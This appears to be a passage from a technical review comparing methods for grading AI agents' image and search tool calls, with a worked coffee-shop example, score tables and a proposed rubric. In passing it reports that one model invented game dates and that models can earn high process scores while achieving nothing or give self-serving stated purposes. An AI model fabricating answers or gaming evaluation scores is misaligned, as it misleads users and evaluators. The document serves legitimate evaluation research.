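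Graders should therefore receive the tool's description, the model's stated purpose and the relevant earlier results. In Wang and colleagues' phone study, judges were 2.4 to 7.0 points more accurate when they saw 48 screenshots than when they saw only the last one. Adding the agent's reasoning raised accuracy by only about 1.6 points for GPT-5-mini. The reasoning may help more with tool calls, since a grader often can't tell from an image index alone what the model was looking for.

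Context can also bias a grader. A judge that sees the final answer may excuse a bad call that happened to work, and a model's stated purpose may be wrong or self-serving. MM-ToolSandBox's judge must therefore disregard the model's own claims. When grading calls, a reasonable compromise is to use the stated purpose to identify what the model was trying to do, and the image to decide whether it succeeded.

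### When to use several graders

Running the same judge again does little to expose these problems, because a judge that misapplies the rubric once will usually do so again. When Ma and colleagues graded the same trajectories three times with one judge, the success rate varied by less than two points.

When several judges vote, their disagreements can at least show which verdicts are doubtful. RideWay uses a panel of three judges to decide whether an agent succeeded. A person who graded 75 of the same trajectories agreed with the panel on 90.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.813. Agreement was 93.4% when the panel was unanimous and 78.6% when it split two to one.

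An evaluator could therefore send the split verdicts to a person. In this sample, the person would have reviewed 14 trajectories and found three of the seven on which person and panel disagreed. The other four were among the 61 unanimous verdicts, so people should also check a random sample of those. They should grade before they see the panel's verdict. OSWorld-Pro had its reviewers grade first after finding that reviewers who only commented on someone else's labels spotted individual errors but struggled to give comprehensive feedback.

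## One response scored by each method

Most of the methods would give the coffee-shop response a good score, although it contains one unnecessary call and two with faulty arguments. Call 1 enlarged the price list, which was already legible. Call 2 enlarged the receipt by mistake, call 3 enlarged the shop's sign in photo 1, and call 4 searched for the opening hours without the shop's name. The final answer was still right. The reference trajectory contains only the zoom on the sign and a search that includes the shop's name and town.

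### The scores side by side

A dash means that the method does not grade that aspect.

| Method | Need | Tool choice | Arguments | Score or label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, end-to-end | — | Same tools as the reference | — | Right answer, right tools |
| Agent-X, tool precision | Extra calls score 0 | One or two calls match | — | 1/4 or 2/4 |
| Agent-X, tool accuracy | — | — | Only through the output | 3/4 |
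| Agent-X, context score | Extra calls score 0 | — | Call 3 full marks, call 4 half | 1.5/4 |
| M³-Bench | Extra calls lower precision | Must match the reference | Similarity of wording | Recall 2/2, precision 2/4, argument similarity 1 |
| MM-ToolSandBox, final state | — | — | — | No fault |
| MM-ToolSandBox, judge | — | Valid | Only through the outcome | Pass on all five criteria |
| VisualToolBench | — | — | — | 1, or 0.71 and a fail |
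| Agentic-MME | Overthink 0.67 | Pass | Pass | All checkpoints passed |
| VTC-Bench | One or two effective calls | — | — | Efficiency 25% or 50% |
| AdaptMMBench | Tool required and used | Graded together with arguments | Call 2 fails | Right decision, tool effectiveness 3/4 |
| *With Tools or Because of Tools?* | Judged afterwards | — | — | Repaired by the tool |
| MFCL Vision | — | — | — | Right answer |
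| WebWatcher | Call 1 redundant | — | — | B (reject), if the judge sees the photos |
| TAR | Support from the whole trace | — | — | Requires the model's probabilities |
| *ToolTurns* | Call 1 unnecessary | Part of the need label | Part of the need label | Relevance about 0.5 |
| Agent Seer | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | At most 0.95 |

Comparing the steps in order gives an Agent-X tool precision of 1/4. Both sequences start with a zoom, but the model's second call is another zoom where the reference has a search, and its last two calls are extra. Call 1 earns the only point, even though it is the only call the model didn't need, because the score doesn't depend on which photo the model enlarged. Pairing the steps to get the most matches gives 2/4, for calls 3 and 4. A model that made only the vague search would also score 1/2, for one matched step and one omitted step.

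Another measure from Ashraf and colleagues, the context score, comes closer to grading arguments. It measures whether each step used the right parts of the input. Call 3 would get full marks, and call 4 would get half marks for leaving out the name. Call 2 would get 0 for being an extra step, so readers couldn't tell from the score that the model had enlarged the wrong photo.

M³-Bench's result depends on how similar the two search queries are. A similarity of 0.7, for example, is high enough for the searches to count as a match but too low to be included in the average for argument similarity. That average then covers only the zoom on photo 1, so the response gets a perfect argument score despite its poor query.

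The VisualToolBench score depends on what the task's author considers essential. Suppose the rubric gives 5 points each for the price and the opening hours and 4 for naming the shop. An answer that gets the price and hours right but doesn't name the shop scores 10/14, or 0.71. It fails because criteria worth 4 or more points are critical, and an answer must meet all of the critical criteria to pass.

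In Agentic-MME, the model passes the image checkpoint because one of its three crops shows the sign. The two extra calls affect only the Overthink score, which is (4 − 2) / (2 + 1) = 0.67.

The wrong photo barely lowers Agent Seer's total, because the method averages its scores. Suppose the judge gives the vague query 5 out of 10 for its value and everything else full marks. The four calls' argument scores are then 1, 0.33, 1 and 0.92, which average 0.81. With full marks for need, choice and order, the total is 0.95.

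MM-ToolSandBox's final-state check finds no fault because the response should leave the apps' records unchanged, and it does.

### What happens to each call

The methods that grade each call separately disagree most about the last two calls. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* labels whole trajectories, but its labels can also describe single calls.

| Method | Call 1: price list | Call 2: receipt | Call 3: sign | Call 4: vague search |
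|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool precision, in order | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool precision, best match | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *ToolTurns* | Unnecessary | Questionable | Appropriate | Questionable |
| *Making Every Tool Call Count* | Redundant | Off-goal | Unused | Necessary |
| *With Tools or Because of Tools?* | Redundant confirmation | Failed | Missed opportunity | Genuine contribution |

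A "missed opportunity" is a call that returns new and correct information that the model then ignores. The zoom on the sign gets this label, although it is the best call in the response. The careless search gets the best label because it happened to work. The *ToolTurns* judge, which disregards what a call returned, rates the zoom higher than the search.

The label "repaired by the tool" is also too broad, because the price was right with and without tools and only the opening hours improved. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing each part of the answer separately.

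### A combined rubric

The following rubric is a new synthesis of these methods, and nobody has tested it. A grader fills in four fields for each call:

- **Need**, judged in advance. A call is *needed* if the model lacked information that the answer required and the tool could plausibly supply it. It is *reasonable* if the model might have managed without it but had a specific doubt to settle. It is *unnecessary* if the information was already clear, was irrelevant, or was something the call had no realistic chance of supplying.
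- **Tool choice.** The tool is *suitable* or *unsuitable* for the model's stated purpose, whatever the arguments.
- **Arguments.** Software checks each argument against the schema. The grader then compares each valid argument with the image and marks it *correct*, *incomplete* or *wrong*.
- **Effect on the answer.** The result *helped*, *changed nothing* or *misled* the model.

The grader completes the first three fields before seeing what the call returned. A grader who can't judge a field should leave it blank and note what is missing. The grader also lists any needed call that the model never made.

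| Call | Need | Tool choice | Schema | Image | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: price list | Unnecessary | Suitable | Valid | Correct | Changed nothing |
| 2: receipt | Needed | Suitable | Valid | Wrong photo | Changed nothing |
| 3: sign | Needed | Suitable | Valid | Correct | Changed nothing |
| 4: search | Needed | Suitable | Valid | Incomplete: no shop name | Helped |

These labels show a developer what to fix. The model chose suitable tools, but it should stop enlarging legible photos, select the right photo and use what it reads in its next query. A developer who also wants a single number can use the share of calls without a fault in the first three fields, which is 1/4 here. That number should exclude the effect, because a bad query could still get a good result by luck.

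The grader needs enough of the trajectory to judge the arguments. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), a study of how judges verify arguments, gives its judges only the last few steps and cuts each tool result to 1,000 characters, because judges in practice often receive shortened records. If the record of the coffee-shop response left out call 3, the grader wouldn't know that the model had already read the shop's name, and the vague query might look like the best one available.

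### Rules for hard cases

Retrying a failed call is reasonable if the model has changed the faulty argument or if the error may have been temporary, such as a brief server outage. Repeating the call unchanged after an error message has named a missing argument is unnecessary. In one *ToolTurns* conversation, the user wanted the date of a basketball game in October 2026. The model made ten requests for games from the 2023 season, and each returned an error or another team's games. All ten had the wrong season, and the later ones were also unnecessary because earlier results had shown that such requests didn't help.

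Cropping an image to confirm a reading is reasonable if the detail is small, blurred or partly hidden, or if two readings conflict, whether or not the crop reveals a mistake. Otherwise it is unnecessary. Some kinds of image justify more checking than others. Ma and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded in 55.4% of scenarios with documents, charts or tables, but only 37.2% of those with software screenshots, which often contain dense, small text.

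An image index can be off by one because some tools number images from 0 and others from 1. If the schema states the numbering, an index that points to the wrong photo is wrong and gets no partial credit. If the schema doesn't state it, the grader should also record a fault in the schema, because the developer may need to fix the tool's description rather than the model. If the index is off by one in every call, the errors probably come from a single misunderstanding, and a developer should treat them as one problem. An index other than the expected one is still correct if its photo shows the same evidence.

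**When a vague query succeeds**, the argument is still incomplete, and the effect field records that the search helped. The model may leave out a detail if it has good reason to expect the tool to supply it. If the search tool is described as using the user's location, the coffee-shop query doesn't need the town. It still needs the shop's name, because there may be several coffee shops nearby.

To find needed calls that the model never made, the grader should check whether the model had evidence for each part of its answer. A lucky guess doesn't excuse a missing call, but a model that answers reliably without the tool doesn't need one. Missing calls must count in the total. Otherwise, if the coffee-shop model had skipped its search, its score would rise from 1/4 to 1/3, because one of its three remaining calls would be free of faults. Counting the missing search keeps the score at 1/4.

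Evaluators should also report missing and unnecessary calls separately, because a model can make both mistakes and overall accuracy does not distinguish them. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 skipped some calls it needed and made others it did not need.

### Testing the rubric

An evaluator can test a model judge by planting errors in tool calls. For one of its test sets, *Judges Follow the Reference* pairs 2,334 correct calls with 2,334 wrong ones, each made by changing a single argument. A similar test for images could change the image index or move the crop box off the evidence. A good judge would lower the mark for arguments but not the mark for tool choice.

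The evaluator should then report the judge's agreement with people for each field, since a judge may be good at recognising suitable tools but poor at checking photos. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) does this for tool calls in general, using 321,648 evaluations to break down judges' reliability by measure, difficulty and other conditions.

### Which method for which purpose

To rank models, evaluators should mainly use task success, judged from the final answer or, for tasks that change records, from the final state together with a judge's verdict. These measures allow different routes to a solution. A model can score well on the quality of its process while achieving nothing. In *ToolTurns*, GPT-5.4-mini scored at least 0.9 on the quality rubric in 63 conversations where it resolved none of the user's requests. Across the nine models, how often a model gave up predicted its success much better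 than its rubric score did, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

A fair ranking also requires the same setup for every model. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate was 7.7 points higher when it called tools by writing code than when it used structured calls, while Kimi 2.6 did better with structured calls. Small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference, since repeating the whole test three times gave a standard deviation of 1.2 points for GPT-5.4.

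Even a good measure of success can hide important differences. In another conversation about the basketball game, the *ToolTurns* judge failed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-OSS on the same request. Claude had found a date and admitted that it couldn't confirm the starting time, while GPT-OSS had invented dates for three games.

To diagnose failures, a developer should apply the combined rubric to a sample of trajectories, including some with correct answers to catch lucky successes like the coffee-shop response. For crops, the most useful test is to check whether the returned image contains the evidence. Comparing runs with and without tools can show which kinds of task the tools help with, and blocking one call at a time can show which calls matter. Agent-X's tool precision is less useful here, because a low score may mean only that the model took a different route.

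A filter for training data should check more than whether the answer is correct, since the coffee-shop response would pass that test. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* recommends crediting tools for the information they add, not for appearing in successful trajectories. This is sensible, but the vague search did add information, so the filter should also check the arguments.

A developer could keep a whole trajectory with a faulty call as context but train the model only on the good calls. Discarding every such trajectory would remove examples of models correcting their mistakes, as this model did when it moved from the receipt to the sign.

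Need can also be part of the training reward. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a small model judges only whether each call was necessary, so even a well-written web search counts as unnecessary for a mathematics problem. The reward penalises unnecessary calls but gives no bonus for necessary ones, so a model can't gain by calling more. However, the judge is given only the question, the tool and its input, so it can't detect when a call repeats an earlier one. A poor query also isn't penalised if the search itself was necessary.

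*Making Every Tool Call Count* shows that rewarding necessary calls can reduce repetition. Redundant calls fell from 13.5% of calls to 1.0% when the training method included a term that discourages them. In 58.7% of the trained model's trajectories, every call was necessary and the answer was correct, compared with 39.0% for another model of similar size. Choosing the wrong tool remained the most common fault among the trained model's unnecessary calls, so developers who train models to make fewer calls still need to grade tool choice separately.
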